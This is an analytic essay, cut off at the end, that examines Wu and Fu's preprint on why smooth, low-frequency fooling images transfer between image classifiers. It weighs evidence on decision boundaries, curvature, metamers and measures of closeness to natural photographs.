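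The images may also have failed to transfer because VGG19 itself had little confidence in them. Wu and Fu do not report how confident VGG19 was in any of their images, or for how many generations they ran the evolution. If they stopped while VGG19 still gave "starfish" a confidence of 5%, the images were not fooling images, and their failure on other networks is not evidence about spatial frequency. This explanation is realistic because evolution relies on random mutations, while gradient ascent calculates a helpful direction at every step. Even the long runs on AlexNet left some classes, mostly dogs and cats, with low confidence.

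The search method could also affect transfer when confidence is high. Evolution and gradient ascent both favour changes that raise VGG19's confidence, even for reasons peculiar to VGG19, so this alone can't explain the difference in transfer. But gradient ascent may move an image much further past the boundary in the time available, especially if it maximises the score before the softmax, which can keep rising after the confidence is practically 100%. An image deep inside VGG19's starfish region is more likely to lie inside another network's starfish region than one that has barely crossed the boundary.

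The evolved images may not have been very smooth, either. Nguyen and colleagues chose CPPNs because they produce regular images, meaning ones with symmetry and repetition. But a regular image can still have a good deal of power at high frequencies, as a grid of small, crisp squares does. One of their images for "remote control" contains a grid of buttons, and the one for "baseball" has red stitching on white. Repetition also helped images score higher in the search. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some copies of a repeated element by hand, the confidence often fell, though only a little. Wu and Fu did not measure the power spectra of the evolved starfish images, which would show how smooth they were.

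If the evolved images were both smooth and confidently classified, then low frequency is not sufficient for transfer, which must also depend on something that the four successful methods share and evolution lacks. If they were neither, the row is uninformative. Some defect in this batch of images is quite likely, because the result doesn't match the earlier rate of about a fifth, so the row is weak evidence against the importance of low frequency. The positive result therefore covers only images made with gradients.

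### Where evolved images may lie

Unlike Wu and Fu, who wrote later, Nguyen and colleagues hypothesised that fooling images exist because a classifier learns only to separate classes, not to recognise which inputs are plausible photographs. Its boundaries divide up the whole space, so the region it assigns to "starfish" may be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. An image can therefore lie deep inside the region, and be classified with high confidence, while being far from any photograph. Their diagram places the evolved CPPN images there.

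On this view, an image could be insensitive to small differences between boundaries because it is far from all of them, and it would not need to be close to natural images. This is only a hypothesis, as they measured no distances. It also fits their transfer results poorly. An image deep inside one network's region might be expected to stay inside another's, but about four fifths of theirs did not when the architecture changed. For the hypothesis to fit those results, the regions of two networks would have to differ considerably in the parts of the space that contain no training images.

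In another experiment, they added 9,000 evolved images to the ImageNet training set as a new class, trained a new network on the enlarged set, and ran the evolution again. Median confidence in the evolved images dropped from 88.1% to 11.7%. They also tested the new network on 70 recognisable CPPN pictures that people had bred on a website by picking the ones they liked. It put 45 of them in the new class, although its training set contained no CPPN pictures like them. So CPPN images seem to have a common look that a network can learn to tell apart from photographs. This is some evidence against the idea that they are close to natural images, at least in the features the network used. On handwritten digits, however, 15 rounds of the same kind of retraining did not stop evolution from finding new fooling images.

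### Stability under transformations as a rival explanation

The random transformations smooth the image and also favour images that VGG19 still labels "starfish" after a small change. An image that keeps its label through many small changes probably lies well inside VGG19's starfish region. Replacing VGG19 with ResNet-50 is a different kind of change, but such an image should still be more likely to keep its label. These images may therefore transfer because they are stable, with their smoothness as a by-product.

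The Fourier-basis images are evidence that stability does not fully explain transfer. Their formula contains no transformations, yet they transferred to the four networks at 72% to 83%, no worse than the images that VGG19 had to recognise in every rotated and shifted copy. Combining the two methods raised the average over the four networks from 76.5% to 80%, a difference well within sampling error. If selecting for stability had a large effect, the gain would probably have been bigger.

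But smooth images are stable under shifts even without being selected for stability, because a shift of a pixel or so hardly changes a broad shape. Selecting for stability also makes images smoother, so the two properties probably rise together in all four successful methods, and the experiment cannot separate them.

Wu and Fu did not try two further sets of images that would help separate the effect of frequency from that of stability. One would contain only high frequencies but stay stable, for example a fine texture that VGG19 detects wherever it appears, made under random transformations with all low frequencies removed at each step. The other would be smooth but unstable: the experimenter would remove all high frequencies and stop the search as soon as VGG19's label changed to "starfish". The smooth images should transfer better, despite their small margin, if frequency is what matters,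 and the textures should if it is stability.

A detail of the earlier work weakly supports the stability explanation. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved pixels directly on ImageNet, they averaged AlexNet's confidence over ten crops of each image, taken from the centre and corners and including mirror images. The corner crops are shifted about 15 pixels from the central one, so averaging favours images that keep their label when shifted. If Nguyen and colleagues also did this for the CPPN images, and Wu and Fu did not, that could partly explain why about a fifth of the earlier images transferred but almost none of the later ones did. Neither paper describes its method in enough detail to confirm this.

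### Giving photographs the features of fooling images

The fooling images were a means to an end. Wu and Fu wanted adversarial examples that would transfer and that a single trained network could produce for any photograph. They built a generator, the Fooling Transfer Net, that takes a photograph and outputs an altered version. Training minimises a sum of three penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_c + \gamma \mathcal{L}_{rep} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{tv}$$

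The content penalty $\mathcal{L}_c$ grows as the output looks less like the original photograph, according to a standard index of structural similarity. The representation penalty $\mathcal{L}_{rep}$ compares activations in the late layers of VGG19. With $\phi(l_i)$ for the activations of the $i$-th fooling image and $\phi(a_j)$ for those of the $j$-th altered photograph, it is the squared distance between the two averages:

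$$\mathcal{L}_{rep} = \left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(l_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \phi(a_j) \right\|^2$$

The last penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{tv}$, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels and so suppresses noise. The weights $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ balance the loss terms. A successful output looks like the photograph to a person, but its activations in VGG19's deep layers resemble those of a starfish fooling image.

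For comparison with older attacks, which work on one photograph at a time, they also optimised the generator for single images. They measured distortion as the root mean square difference between the pixels of the altered and original photographs:

| Attack | Distortion | Transfer to the four networks | Transfer to Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 3.56 | 1–2% | 0% |
| JSMA | 3.21 | 0–2% | 0% |
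| DeepFool | 3.98 | 28–34% | 1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.55 | 2–3% | 0% |
| Fooling Transfer Net | 3.41 | 93–98% | 94% |

The comparison favors the new method. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches the target class on the source model. Its images therefore tend to lie just across that model's boundary, and a slightly different boundary can leave them outside the target class. Wu and Fu make this point when explaining why such attacks transfer badly. DeepFool was published as a non-targeted method. If its rates of 28% to 34% include any wrong label, they are not comparable with targeted rates. If they include only "starfish", Wu and Fu must have adapted the method, but they do not say how.

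The most useful comparison for the question of frequency is the one between different sets of fooling images. Wu and Fu trained the generator on the output of each of the four successful methods, tuned each version for its best effect, and reported the transfer rate divided by the distortion. Multiplying their ratios by their distortions gives back the transfer rates, which they did not print:

| Fooling images used | Distortion | Inception-v3 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet | Clarifai |
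|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | 10.13 | 40% | 44% | 47% | 43% | 30% |
| Fourier basis | 10.28 | 46% | 55% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Transformations and Fourier basis | 10.34 | 66% | 70% | 67% | 73% | 56% |
| Gradient-trained CPPN | 5.21 | 69% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 63% |

The gradient-trained CPPN is about twice as good as the next method on the published ratios. The recovered rates show that this lead comes almost entirely from lower distortion. The CPPN's transfer rate is about the same as the combined method's on Inception-v3 and ResNet-18, lower on ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and higher only on Clarifai. Each version was tuned separately, so some of the difference in distortion may come from different balances between the penalties.

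The experiment lacks a generator trained on unrestricted noise. Wu and Fu mention adversarial examples made from high-frequency fooling images, and remark that they differ from those made from low-frequency ones, but they give no transfer rates for them. Without that control, one can't tell whether the altered photographs transfer because the fooling images are low-frequency. Matching the late-layer features of any image that the classifier confidently labels a starfish might be enough, or the penalty on pixel noise might contribute by making the perturbations smoother.

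The 2019 experiment found that the mean and variance of VGG19's activations in three late layers were similar within each kind of fooling image but different between low-frequency and high-frequency images, although VGG19 gives both kinds the same label. The paper concludes that low-frequency images have specific properties that ensure transfer. The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion, because two sets of pictures that look very different will usually produce different activations, and a difference inside the source model does not show which activations another network would share.

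The tables are also inconsistent. In the comparison with an older universal attack, which adds one fixed perturbation to every photograph, the generator transfers to Inception-v3 at 92% with a distortion of 5.68. The best rate recovered above is 69% with a distortion of 5.21, and such a small increase in distortion seems unlikely to add 23 points. The new figures give a ratio of transfer rate to distortion of 16.2, but Wu and Fu had already tuned each version for its best effect and reached only 13.3 on that network. They do not explain the gap. They acknowledge elsewhere in the preprint that the universal attack, which transfers at 41% to 63% on the four networks, is also non-targeted.

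### The state of the preprint and attempts at replication

Wu and Fu posted four versions between August 2019 and June 2022, and the text shows signs of an unfinished draft. The version under the single name Wujunde prints the comparison with older attacks twice, with identical transfer rates but different distortions for the Carlini–Wagner attack (22.55 and 4.55). The universal generator's distortion also appears as both 7.68 and 5.68, always with the same 92%. Different distortions normally mean different images, which would rarely give exactly the same rates on five classifiers.

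The same version describes an experiment to count how many independent perturbation directions transfer, but has rows of dots where the numbers should be. The later text omits the experiment.

None of this shows that the main result is wrong, and careless editing alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of about 70 points. But the exact percentages deserve little trust, and the result rests on one team's work with one main target class. For other classes, Wu and Fu refer readers to a project page without giving its address. The choice of "starfish" could affect the success rate in both directions. Classifiers rarely mistake natural images for starfish, which keeps accidental successes low, but a smooth orange shape on blue may come close to simply depicting a starfish.

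No one appears to have repeated the experiment. The work most similar to its second stage is *LFAA* (Wang, Shi and Wang, 2023), a targeted attack that also trains a generator to alter photographs so that the result transfers. Wang, Shi and Wang observed that replacing the high-frequency part of one image with that of another can mislead a classifier. Their generator therefore produces perturbations that carry high-frequency information, which they add to the low-frequency part of the photograph. Because they alter photographs, they don't test fooling images, but their work gives some reason to doubt that targeted transfer always depends on low frequencies.

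To test whether people could guess the labels networks give to fooling images, the psychologists Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers collected 20 that at least nine of ten networks classified the same way with high confidence (*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, 2020). The ten included ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and close relatives of VGG19 and DenseNet. Two networks picked at random agreed on the label of one of these images more than 90% of the time, more often than for ten of the CPPN images that Nguyen's team had evolved on AlexNet. This confirms that widely transferable fooling images exist outside the 2019 preprint. But Dujmović and colleagues chose the images for their agreement, so the study gives no transfer rate, and they did not sort the images by spatial frequency.

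## What it means to be sensitive to differences between decision boundaries

Wu and Fu write that a high-frequency fooling image may be "sensitive to the difference of model boundaries", but they do not say how to measure this. A workable definition is that an image is sensitive if its label changes when the same image is given to a different classifier. This differs from the margin, which is measured by moving the image while keeping the classifier fixed.

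### The lead of the target class

For a target class $y$, let a classifier's lead on an image $x$ be the gap between the target's score and the highest rival score:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x)$$

The classifier outputs $y$ whenever the lead is positive. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) uses a closely related quantity, the logit gap, to compare networks from repeated training runs.

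Write $m_A$ for the lead on the source model and $m_B$ for the lead on the test model. The image keeps its label on the test model if $m_B(x) > 0$, which is the same as

$$m_A(x) - m_B(x) < m_A(x)$$

The left side is how much the lead falls when model B replaces model A. Suppose VGG19 gives an image a score of 12 for "starfish" and 5 for the nearest rival, "pizza", so the lead is 7. If ResNet-50 gives the same two classes 8 and 6, the lead has fallen by 5 and the label is still "starfish". If it gives them 4 and 6, the lead has fallen by 9 and the label changes to "pizza". An image can therefore fail to transfer because its lead on the source model was small or because the lead fell a lot.

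Networks can use different scales for their scores. Multiplying all of model B's scores by ten would change the fall without changing any label. The inequality would still be correct, but comparing falls across networks requires first putting their scores on a common scale.

An image's sensitivity is the probability that it loses its label on a test model drawn at random from some population, such as ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet from different initial weights:

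$$S(x) = P_B\big(m_B(x) \le 0\big)$$

The definition has to specify the population of classifiers, since an image may keep its label across random initial weights but lose it when the architecture changes. If the leads across the population are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the sensitivity is $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For a mean lead of 2, the sensitivity is about 2% if the standard deviation is 1 and about 31% if it is 4.

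This formula does not include the lead on the source model. Making a fooling image involves searching for a high lead on that model, and the search exploits the model's peculiarities, so the lead there will usually be well above the average for other models. It would be a fair guide to $\mu$ if the image were chosen without reference to any model.

### Sensitivity as a property of single images

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that transfer must be defined for one image at a time. Other researchers had doubted that similar boundaries explain transfer, partly because swapping the source and test models changes the transfer rate, although similarity is symmetric. Katzir and Elovici reply that the overall similarity of two boundaries does not determine whether a particular image transfers. An adversarial example transfers exactly when the test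 model has a boundary between it and the original photograph, so the transfer rate depends on the images tested. The asymmetry is also unsurprising because images made on model A have a high lead on A by construction.

Katzir and Elovici also measured something very close to $S(x)$. They trained a convolutional network on the MNIST digits and made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 test images. They then trained 100 more networks that differed from the first only in their random initial weights, and recorded the share of these networks that each example fooled. This share had an average standard deviation of only 0.02 among examples made from the same image, compared with 0.18 across all 100,000 examples. Roughly 1% of the variance was therefore between examples from the same image, and nearly all the rest came from the choice of image.

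A transfer rate does not show this kind of variation. A rate of 76% could mean that every image fools 76% of networks, or that 76% of the images fool every network and the others fool none. Wu and Fu tested each method's images on five classifiers, so they could have reported how many each image fooled, but they give only the rate for each classifier.

### Small leads and large falls

Wu and Fu explain two kinds of failure the same way, though the causes differ. An adversarial example made with the smallest possible perturbation is fragile because its lead on the source model, the gap between the top two logits, is close to zero. They say that high-frequency fooling images are also sensitive to boundary differences, but a fooling image has high confidence by definition, and *SPOOF* (2025), a study of fooling images, uses confidence in the target class as a standard measure of attack strength.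 A confidence of 99% among 1,000 classes requires a lead of at least 4.6, and the lead is 11.5 if the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the other classes.

A minimal perturbation is more likely to fool a second network if it is made slightly longer. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) moved from an MNIST digit image in a straight line until one network's label changed, then measured how far along the same line a second network's label changed. In the direction of an adversarial example, the first (source) network's boundary was 1.64 units away on average, and the average gap between the two networks' boundaries was 0.32. The gap grew to 0.63 when the second network had undergone adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. They used perturbations of length 5, which go about 3.4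 units past the source network's boundary on average and so usually cross the second network's boundary as well.

The rule about leads can be stated in terms of distance. If the line crosses each boundary only once, the example transfers when it is further past the source model's boundary than the test model's boundary is. Using distances also avoids the problem of different score scales.

A confidently classified fooling image has a large lead on the first network, so if it fails on another network, that lead must have fallen a lot. Large falls happen even between very similar networks, as when evolved images changed label between two copies of AlexNet. Wu and Fu give no confidence figures for their noise images, so one has to assume that the lead was large.

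The margin may still be small despite the high confidence, and a slight shift in the boundary could then greatly reduce that confidence. But an image can also fail on another model when both its lead and its margin on the source model are large.

### Two linear models

Consider two models, A and B, that compute a single score for the target class and output that class when the score is above 5. An image has one low-frequency coordinate, $s$, and 100 high-frequency coordinates, $n_1, \dots, n_{100}$. Both models give $s$ a weight of 1. Each also gives every high-frequency coordinate a weight of 0.2 or −0.2, with the signs chosen at random and independently for the two models:

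$$f(x) = s + \sum_{i=1}^{100} w_i n_i, \qquad w_i = \pm 0.2$$

The noise image for model A has $s = 0$, and each $n_i$ has a size of 0.5 and the same sign as A's weight on that coordinate. The norm of the image, its distance from the all-zero image, is $0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 5$. Each coordinate adds 0.1 to A's score, for a total of 10. On model B, each coordinate adds or subtracts 0.1 at random, so the score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Model B would classify the image as the target only if the signs of its weights matched A's on at least 76 of the 100 coordinates, which has a probability of less than one in ten million.

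A smooth image with $s = 10$ and no high-frequency content scores 10 on both models. Its norm is also 10, twice that of the noise image, so a search that starts from a blank image and favours short distances will find the noise image first.

Plain gradient ascent on model A produces a mixture of the smooth pattern and high-frequency noise. The gradient has a component of 1 along $s$ and ±0.2 along each high-frequency coordinate, so a fifth of its squared length is low-frequency. An image that reaches a score of 10 in this direction has $s = 2$, which adds 2 points, and the noise adds the other 8. On model B, the smooth part still adds 2 points, but the noise adds 0 on average.

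| Image | Norm | Score on A | Score on B | Distance to A's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise fitted to A | 5 | 10 | 0 ± 1 | 2.2 |
| Gradient ascent on A | 4.5 | 10 | 2 ± 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smooth | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.2 |
| Smooth, just past the boundary | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0.04 |

The first three images have the same score and margin on A, but only the smooth one transfers to B. Someone who saw only A's scores and boundary distances could not tell the three apart. Transfer depends on how much of an image's score comes from weights that the two models share. The last image's score comes entirely from a shared weight, but it exceeds B's threshold of 5 by so little that the image would fail if the threshold were 5.2.

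More gradient ascent can make up for this. If the search continues until the image scores 30 on A, then $s = 6$ and the score on B averages 6, which is enough for B to choose the target class more often than not. An image that A classifies very confidently may therefore transfer even if it looks like static, provided that the search also increased a shared component. Optimising for longer would be a useful check on Wu and Fu's result, since the search for their unrestricted images might have stopped too early.

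The models' high-frequency weights can also partly match. If their signs are the same on a fraction $q$ of the coordinates, the noise image scores $10(2q - 1)$ on B, which is above 5 when $q$ is more than three quarters.

In the algebra, transfer does not depend on frequency itself. If the shared coordinate were high-frequency and the other 100 low-frequency, the noise would transfer and the smooth images would not. The example shows how Wu and Fu's result could arise if chance largely determines the high-frequency weights during training, but it does not show that this happens.

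### Noise with the activations of a photograph

In real networks too, an image with a large lead on the source network can lose much of it on another. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from white noise and changed it by gradient descent until its activations at a chosen stage of a network closely matched those of a photograph. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. Activations at every later stage then match as well, so a metamer made at a late stage gets nearly the same class scores as the photograph, and its lead on the source network is about as large as a real picture's.

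Many of these late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people could hardly recognise them. Feather and colleagues also showed late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50 to 28 other vision models, which generally failed to recognise them too. This is strong evidence that an image with an ordinary lead on one network can fail on most others.

Leftover noise can contribute to the result, as well as missing evidence for the class. A metamer may contain a lot of the original white noise in directions that the source network ignores but other networks respond to. In the linear example, adding noise of norm 25 to the smooth image that scores 10 on both models can leave A's score unchanged while shifting B's score by 0 ± 5, which pushes B's score below the threshold about 16% of the time. If Wu and Fu started their unrestricted searches from strong random noise, the leftover noise could have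 reduced transfer in the same way, even if VGG19 ignored it.

Metamers from adversarially trained networks were more recognisable to other models than metamers from standard networks. Intermediate-stage metamers from a version of AlexNet that filters out high frequencies before reducing the resolution also transferred better. Another modified AlexNet, with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex, was about as resistant to adversarial perturbations as the filtered version, but its metamers transferred less well. A model's resistance to small perturbations is therefore not enough to predict whether other models will recognise an image made on it.

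Feather and colleagues smoothed AlexNet's metamers by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. People found the smoothed metamers easier to recognise, but still harder than those from an adversarially trained network. Across models, other networks tended to recognise the same metamers that people did, so smoothing probably helps transfer as well. This is an inference, because the smoothed metamers were tested on people rather than on other networks.

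### Directions that networks share

The linear example has one shared direction. To estimate how many real networks share, Tramèr and colleagues looked for perturbations at right angles to one another that each changed a network's label. The gradient $g$ is the most effective direction for a small step, but others work if they overlap with it enough. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the largest number of perpendicular unit directions that each achieve at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gradient's effect is

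$$k = \min\left\{\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor, d\right\}$$

If 15% of the gradient's effect is enough to change the label, for example, there are up to 44 such directions.

Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 directions per image that fooled a fully connected MNIST network, of which 24.87 also fooled a second, deeper network. For a pair of convolutional networks, only 2.24 of 15.18 directions transferred on average. The convolutional result is more relevant here because VGG19 and Wu and Fu's four named test networks are all convolutional. It suggests that most directions that fool one network may fail on another. However, Tramèr and colleagues did not sort the directions by spatial frequency, and they counted any wrong label as a success.

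Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, dispute these counts. Tramèr and colleagues clipped the perturbed images to keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, which changes the angles between perturbations. When Paiton and colleagues checked 100 MNIST images, no pair of perturbations was still exactly perpendicular. The figure of about 25 shared dimensions is therefore unreliable. This objection applies less to the distances between boundaries, because each distance is measured along a single line and does not require perpendicular directions.

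Shared directions also exist in networks trained on photographs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single small perturbation can fool a network on many different photographs, and that such perturbations often fool other networks too. It attributes this to different parts of a network's boundary having correlated orientations.

Some shared directions come from the data. Tramèr and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, moving an image along the difference between the average images of two classes fools several simple kinds of model. Computing this direction requires no classifier, much as the smooth image in the linear example does not depend on either model's high-frequency weights. But they also built a variant of MNIST on which a linear and a quadratic model were both accurate and both vulnerable, yet adversarial examples did not transfer between them.

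### Decision regions near and far from photographs

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) compared whole regions rather than single directions. They picked three CIFAR-10 training images at random and used two networks to label the same 2,500 points on the plane through them. Most of these points are blends of the three images. The reproducibility score is the share of points that both networks put in the same class, averaged over 500 planes.

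Two training runs of the same architecture agreed on 84% of points for ResNet-18, 81% for VGG-19, 75% for a vision transformer and 67% for MLP-Mixer, which also lacks ordinary convolutions. The convolutional families had very similar decision regions, while the transformer, MLP-Mixer and a fully connected network differed from them and from each other. Wu and Fu's four named test networks and VGG19 are all convolutional, so their high transfer rates may overstate how well smooth fooling images would transfer to a transformer.

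Networks seem to agree less on images that depart even mildly from real photographs. ResNet-18 labelled 95.3% of test images correctly, so two networks with that accuracy must agree on at least 90.6% of them. On the planes, they agreed on 84% of points. The comparison is rough, since the planes ran through training images and necessarily crossed boundaries between classes.

Somepalli and colleagues found a different pattern much further from ordinary photographs. They shuffled the pixels of photographs, which turns them into static with the same colours, and examined planes through the shuffled images. The decision regions on these planes were large and smooth, with few boundaries. They also proved that if a network's output changes slowly enough with its input, the output is nearly constant over almost all images made of random pixels.

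Two networks can both have smooth, uniform regions around static and still disagree about its label. One could label nearly all of it "frog" and the other nearly all of it "bird". The evidence for uniformity consists of plots and a theorem about one network at a time, not reproducibility scores. High-frequency fooling images are also exceptions to the theorem's "almost all". Such a network would give nearly constant output on typical static, but gradient ascent finds a rare noise image that gets a very high score for "starfish". Transfer depends on whether two networks share these rare exceptions, which cannot be determined from random static.

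### The claim about curvature

Wu and Fu argue that high-frequency adversarial examples fail to transfer because the decision boundaries of different models, though similar in some ways, have curvatures that "can not be the same". They say their method avoids this problem because it matches the features of low-frequency fooling images instead of searching for the shortest path across a boundary.

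The curvature of a surface at a point describes how sharply it bends in each direction. A circle's curvature is one divided by its radius, so smaller circles have higher curvature, and a straight line has zero curvature. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a decision boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the surface.

Paiton and colleagues calculated these curvatures for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, using 50 test images and ten adversarial directions per image. Every boundary point they examined curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. They repeated part of the analysis on a much larger network, a WideResNet-70-16, and found largely the same distribution of curvatures. Adversarial training had a larger effect, flattening the boundaries of both networks. They conclude that the training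 method affects curvature and boundary distance much more than the architecture does.

This is evidence against the idea that networks with standard training differ greatly in how curved their boundaries are, but the comparison is narrow. Both architectures belong to the same general family of convolutional networks, and the larger one was tested on only ten images. Paiton and colleagues also report that curvature is consistent across random seeds, which set a network's initial weights. But their detailed seed comparison covers boundary distances and the number of adversarial directions on MNIST, and they used only one seed for each CIFAR-10 model.

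Two boundaries can have the same distribution of curvatures without coinciding. For example, two spheres of the same size have the same curvature everywhere, wherever their centres are. The linear models A and B both have flat boundaries, so their curvatures are identical, but the boundaries meet at an angle of about 78 degrees on average. The noise image fails on B because of that angle. Differences in curvature are therefore not needed to explain why noise fails to transfer, although they may contribute in real networks.

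Networks with flatter decision boundaries do not necessarily agree more on labels. Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, trained networks in several ways, ten times each, and measured how often two runs labeled the same synthetic image differently. The images resembled CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs. Adversarial training, which flattened the boundaries in Paiton and colleagues' experiments, increased the disagreement between runs. Part of the increase may come from lower accuracy, since networks that make more mistakes have more opportunities to disagree.

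One could test Wu and Fu's explanation directly by comparing how the boundaries are oriented at the fooling images. For each image, one would compute the gradient of the starfish lead on VGG19 and on ResNet-50, then measure the angle between the two gradients, separately for low and high frequencies. If the gradients line up at low frequencies but are almost perpendicular at high ones, the networks resemble the linear example, and there is little left to explain by curvature.

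## Whether low-frequency fooling images are closer to natural images

The first premise of Wu and Fu's speculation is that low-frequency fooling images are closer to natural images than high-frequency ones are. Smooth images do score better if closeness means having a similar power spectrum, but a simple model based on the spectrum also assigns a blank grey rectangle a higher probability than any photograph. Other measures of closeness do not clearly favour smooth images, and Wu and Fu did not compare their fooling images with photographs. A simpler possible reason the smooth images transfer is that they partly depict a starfish.

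### Three measures of closeness

One measure of closeness is the pixel distance from an image to the nearest photograph in a large collection. This distance depends on contrast as well as frequency. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and in photographs they vary around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 0.25. Two unrelated photographs with 150,528 values each are then typically $0.25 \times \sqrt{2 \times 150{,}528} \approx 137$ apart. A smooth fooling image with the same contrast is also about 137 from a typical photograph, but faint static with a standard deviation of 0.05 is only about 99 away, and a flat grey image is about 97 away.

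A large collection is more likely to contain a near match for the smooth image, since photographs of skies and sunsets may share its broad layout. If the best match has a correlation of 0.7 with it, the distance falls to 75. Which kind of fooling image is closer in pixel distance therefore depends on the images' contrast and the photographs in the collection.

Another measure is the image's probability under a statistical model of photographs. The simplest model treats the amplitude $a_i$ of each wave pattern as an independent draw from a bell curve centred on zero, whose variance $\sigma_i^2$ is the average power of that pattern in photographs. An image is less probable the larger this sum is:

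$$D^2 = \sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

This is a squared distance from the average image, with each direction scaled by its variance. Statisticians call it the squared Mahalanobis distance.

One can also measure distance using a classifier's features, the activations in one of its late layers. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations for an image $x$, the distance between $x$ and a photograph $z$ is $\|\phi(x) - \phi(z)\|$.

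These measures can contradict each other. An adversarial example is very close to a photograph in pixels, but its late features resemble those of another class. Many of the metamers that Feather and colleagues made look like static, but their late features nearly match a photograph's. In the source model's features, such an image can be closer to a photograph of a starfish than a second starfish photograph is.

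### The spectral argument

The probability model gives the premise its best support. Under the $1/f^2$ law, the variance of a wave pattern is proportional to $1/f^2$, so a pattern with energy $E$ increases the squared distance in proportion to $E f^2$. The same energy therefore adds $64^2/2^2 = 1{,}024$ times as much at 64 cycles per picture as at 2. With exponents of 1.6 and 3.2, the ends of the typical range for photographs, the factors are 256 and about 65,500. For all three exponents, pixel-level noise is much less probable than a smooth shape of the same strength.

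Scoring whole images gives a different result. The table compares three 256-pixel-wide images with the same total power. It includes the roughly 51,000 wave patterns between 1 and 128 cycles per image.

| Image | Squared distance, scaled by variance |
|---|---|
| Soft blob, with all its power between 1 and 2 cycles | 66 |
| Typical photograph | 51,000 |
| White noise | 250,000 |

The squared distance from the average image is about five times as large for white noise as for a typical photograph. The blob's squared distance is nearly 800 times smaller than the photograph's, so it is far more probable under the model than a real picture. The most probable image is flat grey, which has a distance of zero.

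This happens because a photograph can differ from the average image in so many ways. Each of the 51,000 patterns usually departs from zero by about one standard deviation, and the departures add up. Almost no photograph is near the average image, even though the probability density is highest there.

A fairer test is whether an image's squared distance is close to a photograph's, which the model predicts will be within a few hundred of 51,000. The smooth blob is about 51,000 too low and the noise is about 200,000 too high, so both are far outside that range. The blob is still closer to the typical value, but by a factor of four instead of a thousand.

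### Smooth images that are not photographs

An image can pass this test without looking natural. Randono's cloud noise depicts nothing, but it gets the same score as photographs because it has the same spectrum. An abstract CPPN pattern of soft, overlapping bands may get a similar score. However, the network that Nguyen and colleagues retrained put most of the CPPN images it was given into a separate class from photographs, and the evolved CPPN images in the 2019 experiment almost never transferred.

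Sharp photographs cause the opposite problem, because edges, fur and printed text need high frequencies. Under an exact $1/f^2$ law, blurring a photograph until nothing remains above 32 cycles per picture removes 29% of the power but 94% of the squared distance, since most wave patterns have frequencies above 32 cycles. The blurred copy is therefore much more probable under the model than the original.

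A better model of photographs would account for edges and objects as well as power at each frequency. Low frequency alone would no longer guarantee a high probability under such a model, so one would have to score each fooling image individually.

The classifier's confidence can't replace these measures, because a trained network's region of high confidence for a class extends far beyond the photographs of that class. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) found this in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* by estimating how many dimensions the region has. They took a random flat slice of $d$ dimensions through a training photograph of a different class, then searched the slice for an image that the network assigned to the target class with at least 50% confidence.

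The estimate relies on the fact that two flat surfaces in a $D$-dimensional space generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least $D$, as two planes do in three-dimensional space. So if a slice needs $d^*$ dimensions to hit the target region reliably, the region has about $D - d^*$ dimensions.

Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. For a ResNet trained on these images, every class region had more than 3,000 dimensions, but about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance among the photographs in a class. A confident label is therefore weak evidence that an image resembles a photograph.

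Transfer isn't strong evidence that a fooling image is close to natural images either, because several networks can share a large region. Fort and colleagues also studied ensembles, which average the confidences of several networks, and found that for small ensembles the number of missing dimensions, $d^*$, grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks. If each network accounted for 72 missing dimensions, an ensemble of five would still have a class region of about 2,700 dimensions. A region that large could contain many images that fool all five networks but are far from any photograph.

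### The comparison of deep features

Wu and Fu's only measurement that bears on the premise compares the mean and variance of VGG19's late activations, which differed between the two kinds of fooling image. They give no figures and didn't include photographs in the comparison. If the mean activation were 5 for photographs, 8 for low-frequency fooling images and 2 for high-frequency ones, the two kinds of fooling image would differ greatly but be equally far from photographs.

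One could test the premise by running photographs of starfish through the same layers and measuring how far each fooling image is from the nearest photograph. Using ResNet-50 or another test model would be better still, since an image optimised on VGG19 may, like a metamer, resemble a photograph only in VGG19's features.

The mean and variance are also coarse summaries. If Wu and Fu computed them over all positions in the image, they discarded information about where each feature occurs. Scattered patches of starfish texture could then give nearly the same values as a complete starfish.

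### Distance from a known manifold

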